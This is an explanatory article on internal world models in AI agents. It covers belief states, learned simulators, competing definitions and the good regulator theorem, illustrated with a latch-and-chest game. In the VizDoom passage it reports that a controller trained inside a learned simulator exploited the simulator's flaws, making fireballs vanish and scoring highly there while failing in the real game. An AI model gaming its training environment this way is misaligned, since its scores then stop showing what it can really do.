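# Internal world models in AI agents: what the term means and how their predictions can be tested

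## What does an agent have to predict about its environment?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information, chooses an action, and then takes in the result. Its environment is everything it acts on and receives information from, such as a board game, a website or a warehouse floor. An internal world model is information inside the agent that tracks the state of its environment or predicts how that environment will change. An agent with such a model can compare several actions before taking any of them. Researchers disagree about how much the term covers. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the concept loosely defined and lists uses ranging from learned simulators to video generators. The mathematical framework behind these uses is older and more settled, and it shows what there is to predict.

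### Observation, action, new observation

An agent playing a text game might read that it is in a small room with a wooden chest. The chest may be locked, and it may hold a coin. The agent types a command, the game computes the result and prints more text, and the agent types again. A robot goes through the same loop, but it receives camera images instead of text and sends motor commands instead of typed ones.

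The observation is the text the game prints. The state is the set of facts about the environment at a given moment that, together with the agent's action, determine the chances of what happens next. Here those facts include whether the chest is locked and whether it contains a coin, but neither fact appears in the printed text. Four different states (locked or unlocked, with or without a coin) therefore produce the same description, and the command "open the chest" does not have the same result in all of them.

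The missing information can be as simple as a speed. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber used a standard control problem in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. Earlier versions gave the controller the cart's position, the pole's angle and the rate at which each was changing. Schmidhuber left out the rates. Without them, a single reading is not enough to predict what will happen next, because a tilted pole may be falling or swinging back up, and the controller has to work out which from earlier readings. The controller succeeded only in part. The best runs used exact equations for the cart and pole instead of a learned model. In some of these trials, balancing time rose from about 25 time steps to more than 1,000, but the pole always fell eventually.

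The transition function gives, for every state s and action a, the probability of each possible next state s', written P(s' | s, a). If the chest is unlocked, "open the chest" leads to an open chest with probability 1; if it is locked, the command changes nothing. In many environments, though, an action can have several possible outcomes. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot in an office building that sometimes stays put when it should move and sometimes turns too far, so the same action from the same state can lead to different next states. The paper's formulation also requires that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so that knowing the earlier history would not change them. This is the Markov property, and in practice it means that the description of the state must include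 anything about earlier steps that would improve the prediction.

A second function gives the probability of each observation in the resulting state. The robot's sensors are also unreliable and sometimes register a corridor as a corner. Such an agent has to estimate where it is as well as what will happen next.

### Belief states

Before trying to open the chest, the agent can press the latch, which clicks with probability 0.8 if the chest is unlocked and 0.2 if it is locked. Pressing the latch does not change the lock. At the start, the agent has no reason to favour either possibility, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. These two numbers form its belief state, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given what the agent has observed.

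The agent presses the latch, and the game prints that the latch clicks. The chance of "unlocked and a click" was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance of "locked and a click" was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the total probability of a click was 0.5. The new belief in "unlocked" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Without a click, the belief would have fallen to 0.2.

The agent can also use this belief to forecast the result of a second press. If the clicks are independent given the lock's condition, the probability of another click is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second click would raise the belief in "unlocked" to about 0.94, and silence would return it to 0.5. An observer can compare the 0.68 forecast with what the game prints next, but the agent may never see directly whether the lock is unlocked.

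Kaelbling and colleagues give the general rule. For an old belief b, an action a and a new observation o, the new belief b' in a state s' is

b'(s') = P(o | s', a) × Σ P(s' | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over all the states s the agent might have been in. Zhu splits the calculation into a prediction step and an update step. The prediction step is the sum: it passes the old belief through the transition function, before the observation arrives. The update step multiplies the result by the probability of what the agent then observed, and rescales so that the beliefs add up to 1.

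In the chest example, the prediction step changes nothing because the lock stays as it is. A small corridor example from Kaelbling and colleagues uses both steps. The corridor has four squares in a row from west to east; the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, and an agent that moves into an end wall stays where it is. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each ordinary square, moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step shifts most of the probability one square east. The update step then sets the goal's probability to zero, because the agent would have recognised the goal, and rescales the rest, giving 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, the beliefs are 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Although both observations fit the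 three ordinary squares equally well, the agent now has fairly good grounds to believe it is in the easternmost one.

An agent needs to account for how unsure it is, so Kaelbling and colleagues rejected the option of tracking only the most likely state. Beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 in "unlocked" give the same best guess, but pressing the latch again is far more useful at 0.51. The full distribution, when computed correctly, also contains everything that past actions and observations reveal about the present state, so the agent doesn't need to keep the transcript of the game.

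### Policies, with and without a model

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. One policy for the chest is to press the latch until the belief in "unlocked" passes 0.9 and then open the lid, but to look for a key if the belief drops below 0.1. Under this rule, two clicks in a row are enough for the agent to open the lid. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, but more often they let the agent learn one by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward (say, one point for the coin) strengthens the behaviour that led to it.

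A model-based agent uses an explicit predictive model, given or learned, to work out what its actions would lead to. It can chain its predictions into a rollout, in which each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. For example, it might predict that if it presses the latch it will hear a click, and that it can then open the lid and take the coin. Errors can build up along the chain. One common remedy is to plan several actions ahead, carry out only the first, and plan again from the new observation. Zhu describes this method by its engineering name, model predictive control.

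A model-free agent learns its policy, or an estimate of how much reward each action will bring, directly from experience. After many games it might press the latch twice and then open the chest, although its designers never gave it a component to predict clicks. "Model-free" describes how people built the agent, not what its network learned in training. Zhu acknowledges that a good policy may implicitly capture parts of how the environment works, which is one reason the definition of an internal world model is so contested.

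Neither sort of agent has to predict everything. An agent whose goal is to get the coin can ignore any description of the wallpaper in the game. Zhu calls an internal summary of the past "control-sufficient" if an agent using only the summary could do as well as one using the full history. Ease of prediction is a poor guide to what belongs in such a summary. If a network encodes every observation as the same constant, its next code is perfectly predictable but useless for choosing an action.

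An agent's predictions also have to depend on its action. Models that learn from ordinary video, with no record of what anyone was trying to do, average over the behaviour in the footage. Such a model might learn that chests in games usually open, which doesn't much help an agent decide whether to try the latch or the lid. The agent needs the probabilities of the outcomes that matter to its goal, for each action it could take.

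### Environments that generate what comes next

In some environments, nobody could specify the next observation in advance, even with a full record of the game so far. These generative environments produce each observation as they run, and they can do so in three ways.

Random rules are the simplest case. The program draws a random number to decide whether the latch clicks, as chance decides whether a move in the corridor succeeds. The rules stay fixed, so a good predictor can learn the probabilities, though it cannot predict each draw.

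In procedural generation, an algorithm builds the environment. It might lay out new rooms for each game and choose which chests to lock. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) tests its agent on a car-racing game that makes a new track for every trial. The agent is then unsure of both the current state and which of many possible environments it is in. It has to infer the environment from its observations, and Zhu's equation for the next observation averages over both unknowns.

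The third source is a generative AI model that writes or draws the next observation. Genie, a system from Google DeepMind, was trained on videos without action labels and generates new frames in response to a user's inputs. In the text game, a language model could write the reply to each command. The game might then store no fact about whether the chest holds a coin, and this could remain undecided until the model writes the sentence in which the chest opens. The state of such a game includes the text so far, because that text and the next command affect the probability of each possible reply. Predictions are harder to test in all these environments than in a fixed one, because a sound prediction can assign a low probability to what then happens.

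### From Craik's small-scale model to a learned simulator

In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and respond to situations before they arose. He used "model" to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. For example, Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it reproduces the height of the tide by adding up oscillations of different frequencies. Craik divided prediction into three steps: translating an outside process into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into an event to bring about or expect. He also thought that any such model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the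 thing it imitates.

AI researchers were using the phrase "world model" by 1970. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a robot planner whose world models were sets of logical statements about the positions of the robot, boxes and boundaries. Each operator had a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list to add. To open a chest, such a planner would check that the chest was unlocked, delete "closed" and add "open". This amounts to a handwritten transition function without probabilities. Handwritten models worked badly in realistic surroundings. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned them by the late 1980s, remarking that "the world is its own best model."

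The alternative was to learn the model. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, joined two neural networks, a controller that acts and a model network that predicts the controller's next input. In one version, the model network trains first, on random interactions. Its connections are then frozen, and it serves as an emulator of the environment while the controller learns. Training both at once can focus the model's training on situations the controller encounters, but Schmidhuber warned that a controller misled by a poor model may repeat one action indefinitely, and the model then gets no data on what the other actions would do. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, also learned a model from interaction and used a chain of its predictions to plan.

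Ha and Schmidhuber returned to this design with larger networks. Their agent has a vision part that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a memory part that outputs a probability distribution over the next list, and a very small controller. In the racing game, where the threshold for solving the game was 900 points, the controller averaged 632 when it received only the compressed image and 906 when it also received the memory part's internal activity. The controller did not plan or run rollouts, so the predictive information helped it simply as an input.

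The second game was a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooter *Doom*, in which the agent dodges fireballs. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as a solution. The memory part learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. The researchers then used it in place of the game, training the controller only inside this learned simulator before moving it to the real game. They repeated the training with different values of "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the simulator's predictions.

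| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 1.15, the policy transferred well to the real game, even though the simulator could not keep count of the monsters. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, and the controller survived almost indefinitely in the simulator. In the real game, it then scored slightly below the random-play average of 210. In other early runs, the controller found ways of moving that made half-formed fireballs disappear, which cannot happen in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute such exploits partly to the controller's access to the simulator's hidden activity, and they raised the temperature to add randomness and make the simulator's errors harder to exploit. Finding the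 right temperature required testing in the real game, because the two policies that scored highest in the simulator scored lowest outside it.

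## What do researchers mean by an internal world model?

Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network was part of their agent and, in the *Doom* scenario, also replaced the game. People call such a network a "world model" in either role, although a model inside an agent differs from a substitute for the environment.

Researchers who use the term for something inside the agent disagree about what has to be there. One definition requires an estimate of what each action will do. Another requires a state that a simple function can read from the network's activations. A behavioural definition requires only output that obeys the environment's rules. In computational mechanics, researchers look for the smallest set of distinctions that allows accurate prediction. An agent that only uses a lookup table meets some of these definitions but not others.

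### Simulators, video generators and other models outside the agent

World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from a company that makes software for generating 3D scenes, sorts so-called world models by what they output. A renderer outputs observations, usually images for people to look at. A simulator outputs states, with geometry and physics that a program can compute with. A planner outputs actions. A video generator that produces a drone shot of a city is a renderer. The buildings look right from above, but they stop looking right if the viewer tries to drive through the streets.

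*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, objects that sorting systems by output leaves open what is inside them, since a single internal representation could yield images, states or actions, depending on the query. The laboratory therefore adds a second axis, the form in which a system represents the world. Genie 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora predict images directly. Dreamer, an agent that learns from rollouts of its own model, predicts compressed codes. World Labs' Marble generates explicit 3D structure, including surfaces that a physics engine can use, though these surfaces are not a learned model of how objects move. The laboratory would reserve the term "world model" for systems that represent a state internally, model how it changes and make testable predictions.

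*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades models by capability. A level-one model predicts one step, p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_t), where z is the model's learned representation of the state. A level-two model produces rollouts that stay usable over many steps, change sensibly when the actions change and follow the environment's rules. A level-three model also revises itself when its predictions keep failing. The scheme treats planning separately, so a weather emulator can reach level two without choosing any actions. The levels are useful for comparing models, but they don't specify where a model is located, since a level-two model could be part of an agent or a program on another computer.

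*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) extends the term from models that predict the next state to "world proxies" that can also return memories, skills or safety checks. An agent that searched its own notes on locked chests would be consulting such a proxy. This broader definition no longer separates prediction from other kinds of help, though it may be a sensible way to organise an agent's tools. Popular usage also varies. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes 3D scenes that change over time, then notes that people pursuing human-level AI mean something closer to an internal model of how reality works.

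For agents built on language models, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) distinguishes between a language model that imitates the environment for a separate agent and a single model that both acts and predicts. According to *Internalizing the Future* (2026), most existing agent systems treat the world model as an explicit simulator or external module, which can add computing time and may not match the agent's policy. If a separate language model wrote the replies in the chest game, it would be a learned simulator. Even if it imitated the game perfectly, that would not be evidence that the agent playing the game contained a world model.

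Researchers use the words "explicit" and "implicit" in conflicting ways. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) calls a model explicit if it has a transition function that an agent can query, and implicit if it has predictive structure somewhere in its representations or policy but no separate function to call. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) uses "explicit" for simulators that people write by hand and "implicit" for learned ones. Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network is therefore explicit in the first sense and implicit in the second. From here on, "implicit" has Oh's meaning.

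### An estimate of what each action will do

The definition from reinforcement learning is the most demanding about actions and the least demanding about form. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, count as a world model any estimate P̂ of the transition function whose error stays within a bound ε:

|P̂(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a)| ≤ ε.

They chose this definition because an agent can plan with such an estimate. If the environment has the Markov property, one-step predictions are enough to work out what would happen under any policy. They contrast this definition with work that looks only for a representation of the current state. An agent could register that the chest is locked without having any information about what a key would do.

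Richens and colleagues work with environments that the agent observes in full, but in the chest game the lock is hidden. The game still fits their definition if the agent treats its evidence as the state, for example the number of clicks it has heard minus the number of silences. As long as the agent only presses the latch, this count determines its belief about the lock, and so the chance of another click. At a count of 1, the belief in "unlocked" is 0.8, and another press raises the count to 2 with probability 0.68. An estimate of 0.65 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0.05. The same bound is much looser for rare events. If the lid triggered a trap once in a hundred attempts, an agent that gave the trap a probability of zero would still be within 0.05 of the true value.

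The definition covers any approximation, in any location or form. Richens and colleagues recover a model by giving an agent different goals and recording its choices, without examining its activations. They prove that this works for agents that are competent at a wide enough range of goals. They state that the result shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

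They also require, with good reason, that the estimate be close to the real transition function. An older tradition in decision theory fits beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices, so that the agent acts as if it were maximising something. This may be possible even for an agent that picks commands at random and has learned nothing about chests. Requiring accuracy excludes such agents, but it also excludes an agent with a coherent but mistaken picture of its environment, such as one that always trusts the latch. To recover that kind of subjective model, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model rather than the environment's.

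### A readable state inside the network

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) look inside the network instead. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the living room, a camera turns it into input X, and the network turns the input into motor commands Y. The network's intermediate activations are Z. The candidate world model M is the robot's position on a floor plan, which is much simpler than the room.

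```
X --f1--> Z --f2--> Y
^         |
α         g
|         v
W --φ1--> M
```

Each arrow is a function. The camera is α, the two halves of the network are f1 and f2, and g reads the floor-plan position from the activations. The function φ1 goes straight from the room to the plan, as a person with a tape measure might. The activations contain the world model M if both routes from W to M give the same answer:

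φ1(w) = g(f1(α(w))).

In practice the two sides need only agree approximately.

If g could be any function, this condition would be trivial to meet, because a researcher could pick g at random and define M as its output. Li and colleagues therefore require φ1 and g to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For example, g might be a weighted sum of activations or the value of a single unit, and φ1 might be a judgement that a person can make quickly.

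Simplicity alone still lets in some uninteresting cases, and three further conditions deal with them.

A world model is *learned* if no function as simple as the one that reads it from the network's activations could read it from the input. If weighted sums qualify as simple, the click count fails this condition, because it can be computed by scoring each click in the transcript as +1 and each silence as −1 and adding the scores. Suppose instead that the chest starts locked and each turn of a key flips the lock. The chest is then unlocked after an odd number of turns, and no weighted sum of the transcript shows whether the number is odd or even. If a weighted sum of the activations does show this, the network has computed whether the chest is unlocked. The condition also matters for real language models. Li and colleagues note that simple counts of which words occur together already contain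 a rough linear picture of geography, so map-like information inside a model may have come straight from its data.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. If the designers had trained the network to report whether the chest is locked, it would be unsurprising to find that fact one layer earlier. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

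A world model is *causal* if it affects what the network does. In the complete version, M alone determines the output, so that f2(z) = φ2(g(z)) for some function φ2. Li and colleagues expect to find this only in small artificial tasks. In the partial version, M determines one aspect of the output. They illustrate this with a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was favourable, and it controlled the sentiment of the text without determining the next character. When the researchers held that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive text.

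The causal condition is needed because a network can carry information that it never uses. With thousands of activations, some weighted sum of them will probably match some simple fact about the world. Li and colleagues add that a world model may be *local*, meaning that it works only for some inputs. They suspect that researchers will find at most local models in general-purpose systems.

Their definition does not require a network to represent the effects of actions. They wanted a minimal set of criteria that experimenters could apply now, and they left tests for internal simulation to later work. So a network that represents the lock correctly qualifies even if it contains no information about what a key does, though Richens and colleagues would not call that a world model.

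The two groups also differ on accuracy. Li and colleagues do not treat perfect performance as proof of a world model. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They think arguments about world models are mostly about how a system works and whether its success would carry over to new conditions. They also point out that Genie and the networks Ha and Schmidhuber built do not necessarily contain a world model in this sense.

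Richens and colleagues raise two objections to this kind of evidence. First, researchers usually train the reading function g on labelled examples, so part of the world model may be in g and not in the network. This objection is fair, and limiting g to simple functions only reduces the problem. Second, interventions risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone edits its internal state already assumes that it has a causal model. This objection seems less damaging, because the experiment can fail. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found that in most of the chess-playing networks they examined, the board positions they could read from the activations had no causal role in the next prediction.

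### Output that obeys the rules

A behavioural definition avoids the question of where the model is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states in which each move leads to exactly one next state. A network "recovers" such a world if, after any valid sequence of moves s that leads to a state q,

L^m(s) = L^W(q).

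The left side is the set of continuations the network could generate, and the right side is the set that the rules allow. The network must be able to produce every legal continuation and no illegal one. Trained networks assign at least a tiny probability to almost every continuation, so in practice the researchers ignore those with probabilities below a threshold.

This is equivalent to getting the set of legal next moves exactly right every time. A program can get it nearly right without any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that always gives each of the seven columns the same probability will make a legal next move in more than 99% of states. For this reason, they compare whole continuations and not just single moves.

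Balogh and Jelasity use a weaker requirement, which they call soundness. A network is sound if its chosen next move m(s) is in the set of legal moves W(s) for every valid sequence s that has a legal continuation. It doesn't have to be able to produce every legal move. They weakened the requirement because of a 1967 result showing that, even for quite simple formal languages, no method can always learn exactly the right set of sequences from examples alone. Learning to produce only valid sequences is possible, at least in theory. Soundness also needs no probability threshold, and it applies to worlds too complicated for the finite scheme. None of the chess networks they trained was sound.

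Soundness can be trivial. If the text game always accepts the command "look", an agent that types "look" forever is sound. Soundness also depends on how a program turns the network's probabilities into a move, so the same network might be sound when the program picks the most likely move and unsound when it samples a move from those probabilities.

Neither version accounts for how likely each legal continuation is. Pressing the latch can produce a click or silence whether or not the chest is locked. A network that always gave the two equal probability would break no rule, although it would have learned nothing from the clicks. It would still have to predict a few certain outcomes correctly, for example that a chest that has just failed to open will fail again until somebody unlocks it. The omission hardly matters for games like chess, where the rules fix the result of every move, but in a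 random environment it leaves out most of what there is to predict.

### The fewest distinctions that prediction needs

Computational mechanics starts from the stream of observations, with no prior list of hidden facts such as "locked" or "unlocked". Two histories belong together if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Each such group is a causal state, and the causal states together with the probabilities of moving between them form the model. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, show that this is the smallest representation consistent with accurate prediction. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the aim as attributing as little structure to a system as possible while still predicting it optimally. ("Causal" in this theory has nothing to do with interventions on a network.)

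In the chest game, a click and a silence, in either order, leave the agent where it began, so a predictor can be accurate without storing which came first. The 2,047 possible records of up to ten presses fall into 21 causal states, one for each value of the click count from −10 to 10.

Once the agent's actions are included, two histories h and h' are equivalent if

P(future observations | future actions, h) = P(future observations | future actions, h')

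for every possible series of future actions. This is the first of three kinds of model in Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. The second swaps the roles and predicts the agent's actions from the observations it will receive. The third predicts actions and observations together, as the agent and its environment actually produce them.

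Predicting the game, the agent and their full exchange can require quite different information. Suppose an agent presses the latch three times, whatever it hears, and then tries the lid. Predicting what the game will print after any given command requires the click count. Predicting the agent's commands up to its attempt on the lid requires only the number of presses so far, and predicting the full exchange requires both counts. Baltieri and colleagues argue that researchers who find a structured state inside a network should first establish whether it is a state of the game, the agent or the two together.

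In the main example, the environment has a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and the agent has two actions. "Reset" replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is sometimes wrong. A model of this environment has to cover every possible series of actions, including long runs of "hold", during which evidence about the bit keeps accumulating. Each new degree of belief gives a different forecast, so the model needs infinitely many states.

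Baltieri and colleagues then attach a simple controller, which resets the bit, holds it once or twice, and resets it again. Evidence accumulates only briefly before a reset makes it worthless. The combined system has only five causal states. An environment model that covers only the actions this controller would take has the same five, plus a sixth that it enters when queried about any other action. From then on, it returns only a failure symbol.

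Pressing the latch works much like "hold". An agent that keeps pressing could reach infinitely many degrees of belief. The policy described earlier stops pressing once the belief in "unlocked" passes 0.9 or drops below 0.1. Under that policy, the belief can take only five values: about 0.06, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94. A full model gives a probability of about 0.76 that a third click would follow the first two. The restricted model gives no probability, because this agent would have stopped pressing after the second click and reached for the lid.

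Baltieri and colleagues prove that the restricted environment model always follows from the joint model and has at most one more state. The full environment model has no such general relation to the joint model. A small representation inside a trained network may therefore describe only what happens when the agent acts as it usually does, and could be useless for comparing its habits with an alternative. To find out, researchers have to test what the representation predicts for actions the agent wouldn't normally take.

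These models are idealised descriptions of the environment or the interaction, not of any particular agent. To decide whether an agent has such a model, a researcher has to check whether the agent's internal states distinguish the same histories as the model and give the right probabilities for what comes next.

### Three agents and one chest

Three agents could play the latch game equally well. The first stores the latch's click probabilities, calculates its belief after each press and predicts whether the next press will produce a click. The second keeps only the click count. It opens the lid when the count reaches 2 and looks for a key when it reaches −2. The third has a table with a row for every possible record of up to ten presses. Each row gives the correct command and the correct probability that another press would produce a click.

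| Definition | Calculates beliefs | Counts clicks | Uses a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates what each action will do | Yes | Roughly, by inference from its policy | Yes, for the records it lists |
| Has a readable state that affects its output | Yes, the belief | Yes, the count | Depends on which reading functions count as simple |
| Predicts only replies the rules allow | Yes | Makes no predictions about replies | Yes, for the records it lists |
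| Keeps only the distinctions prediction needs | Yes | Yes, but without the probabilities | No |

The table-using agent meets the first definition because its estimates are correct and the definition sets no conditions on how an agent stores them. It does not meet the last definition because it has separate rows for histories that have the same future, using 2,047 rows where 21 states would be enough.

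Whether the table meets Li and colleagues' definition is less clear than their tic-tac-toe remark suggests. Suppose a network has one unit for each row, which switches on when the record matches that row. A weighted sum of those units can then reproduce any fact about the record, given the right weight for each row. The table therefore passes the basic condition if weighted sums count as simple, but fails if g has to be the value of a single unit, because no unit stands for the count. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the first half of the network with a random function and checking whether the reading still works. It would work just as well with the rows shuffled, so we learn little about the table from a successful reading.

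Interventions show the difference between the agents more clearly. If a researcher changes the second agent's count from 0 to 2, it opens the lid, whatever the record of presses. If the researcher edits one row of the first agent's table, that agent behaves differently only after the record in that row. After an eleventh press, the table has no matching row, but the second agent can keep counting.

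The counting agent contains no probabilities, but an observer can still infer something about the latch from its policy. Suppose the observer knows that the agent should open the lid only when its belief passes 0.9, that the latch is equally reliable for locked and unlocked chests, and that waiting for a count of 2 is a good rule. The latch must then be right more than 75% of the time, since otherwise two clicks would not be enough, and at most 90% of the time, since otherwise one click would be enough. The true figure is 80%, but a single goal only places it within this range. If the same agent also had to choose well between the latch and other gambles, at many different odds, its choices would narrow the range.

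## Must a capable agent contain a world model?

An agent's choices can reveal something about its environment, as the click-counting agent's choices did about the latch. Several theorems based on this idea are meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent must carry information about how its environment works. They are a reply to an objection from robotics.

### Brooks's objection

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) reviewed three early mobile robots, Shakey, the CART and Hilare. Each sensed its surroundings and built a two- or three-dimensional model of them, and a planner then worked out a route using only the model. The robots were very slow, even in specially prepared, mostly static surroundings, and perception and model-building took up much of the computing time. The CART lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun.

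Brooks favoured robots that linked sensors to actions through fairly simple circuits. He argued that most everyday activity is routine and that a robot can respond directly to what is in front of it. He concluded that complete internal models of the environment are impossible to obtain and "not at all necessary" for competent action.

The word "complete" limits Brooks's claim. He also accepted that an observer can legitimately talk about a robot's beliefs and goals even when the robot has no data structures that explicitly represent them. So a proof that capable agents must carry information about their environment in some form would not contradict him.

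### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, had already claimed to prove that modelling is necessary. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a heater that responds to the weather. Here the weather is the system's state S, the heater's setting is the regulator's action R, and together they determine the room's temperature Z. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero if the outcome never varies, so a heater that kept the room at a constant 40 degrees would be optimal even if that temperature were uncomfortable.

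The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action by a fixed rule, R = h(S). Suppose that on cold days the heater sometimes uses one setting and sometimes another, and that they produce different temperatures. Choosing the setting that gives the more common temperature more often would make the outcomes less spread out, so the heater is not optimal. An optimal heater can therefore mix settings only if they produce the same temperature, and the simplest one uses just one setting for each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the weather, and they infer that the brain, as a regulator for survival, must model its environment too.

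This is a much weaker claim than the title. Conant and Ashby themselves say that some optimal regulators are not models, though they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. A worse problem is that h can be constant. If the room is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees with the heater off, "always off" is an optimal rule, and it counts as a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues conclude that the theorem shows only that such a regulator acts deterministically. The proof also assumes that the regulator receives the system's state, so it does not have to infer it. Li and colleagues add that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

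Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading of any mathematics paper, and proposes a version of the theorem that does require a model. In the chest game, the agent would hear a series of clicks and silences, store something in memory, and only then learn which decision it faces, such as whether to try the lid or fetch a key. The stakes would change from one occasion to the next. If they vary enough, any two different beliefs about the lock will call for different choices on at least one occasion, so the agent's memory has to distinguish them. If the agent also stores as little as it can, the contents of its memory correspond exactly to its belief state. This is a much better result, but it applies only to agents that decide perfectly and store nothing unnecessary.

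In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but change what "model" means. They work with deterministic systems and count a regulator as successful if there is a set of good combined states of agent and environment that the system never leaves once it is inside. For each state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states paired with it in this set and treat the list as the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every environment state that is still possible.

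Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but so does a doorstop, whose "belief" about the door never changes because it has only one state. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such models trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, at the other extreme. They also say that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent, since the observer chooses what to count as the agent, its goal and its way of achieving it. Because the theorem applies even to doorstops, we can't use it to determine whether capable agents have anything that doorstops lack.

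### Asking more of the agent

Richens and colleagues get a stronger conclusion by requiring the agent to do well at many different goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent fully observes the state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes, such as setting off a trap that ends the game.

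Suppose the chest is unlocked but has a stiff lid. A pull opens the closed lid with probability 0.3 and otherwise does nothing, and a push shuts it again. The agent can always see whether the lid is open. Can an observer discover the 0.3 probability by giving the agent goals and watching what it does?

The simplest goal specifies which states, or combinations of state and action, the agent must reach, and whether it must do so now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build larger goals by putting sub-goals in a sequence and by allowing alternative sequences, any of which satisfies the goal. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better course depends on the chances of success, so a robot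 that chooses well must be sensitive to them.

An agent, in this framework, is a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns a single action, without randomness. Its failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth up to n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy succeeds).

If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed 90% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition does not specify how the agent works or how it learned.

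### How choices reveal a probability

The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can start with a pull, and then the lid must open on at most k of ten pulls, or it can start with a push, and then the lid must open on more than k. The first action commits the agent to one alternative. After that, it can only keep pulling and shutting the lid, and the result depends on chance. The observer repeats the test with different values of k.

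| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Push |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Push |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Push |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Pull |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Pull |

A perfect agent switches from push to pull at k = 3. Dividing by the number of pulls gives an estimate of 3/10, which happens to be exactly right. The switch shows only that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more pulls would narrow the range.

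An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. With δ = 0.2 it still has to switch at 3, because on either side of 3 the worse option falls too far short of the better one. With δ = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4. The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome. The algorithm gets information about the environment's probabilities only from the agent's choices.

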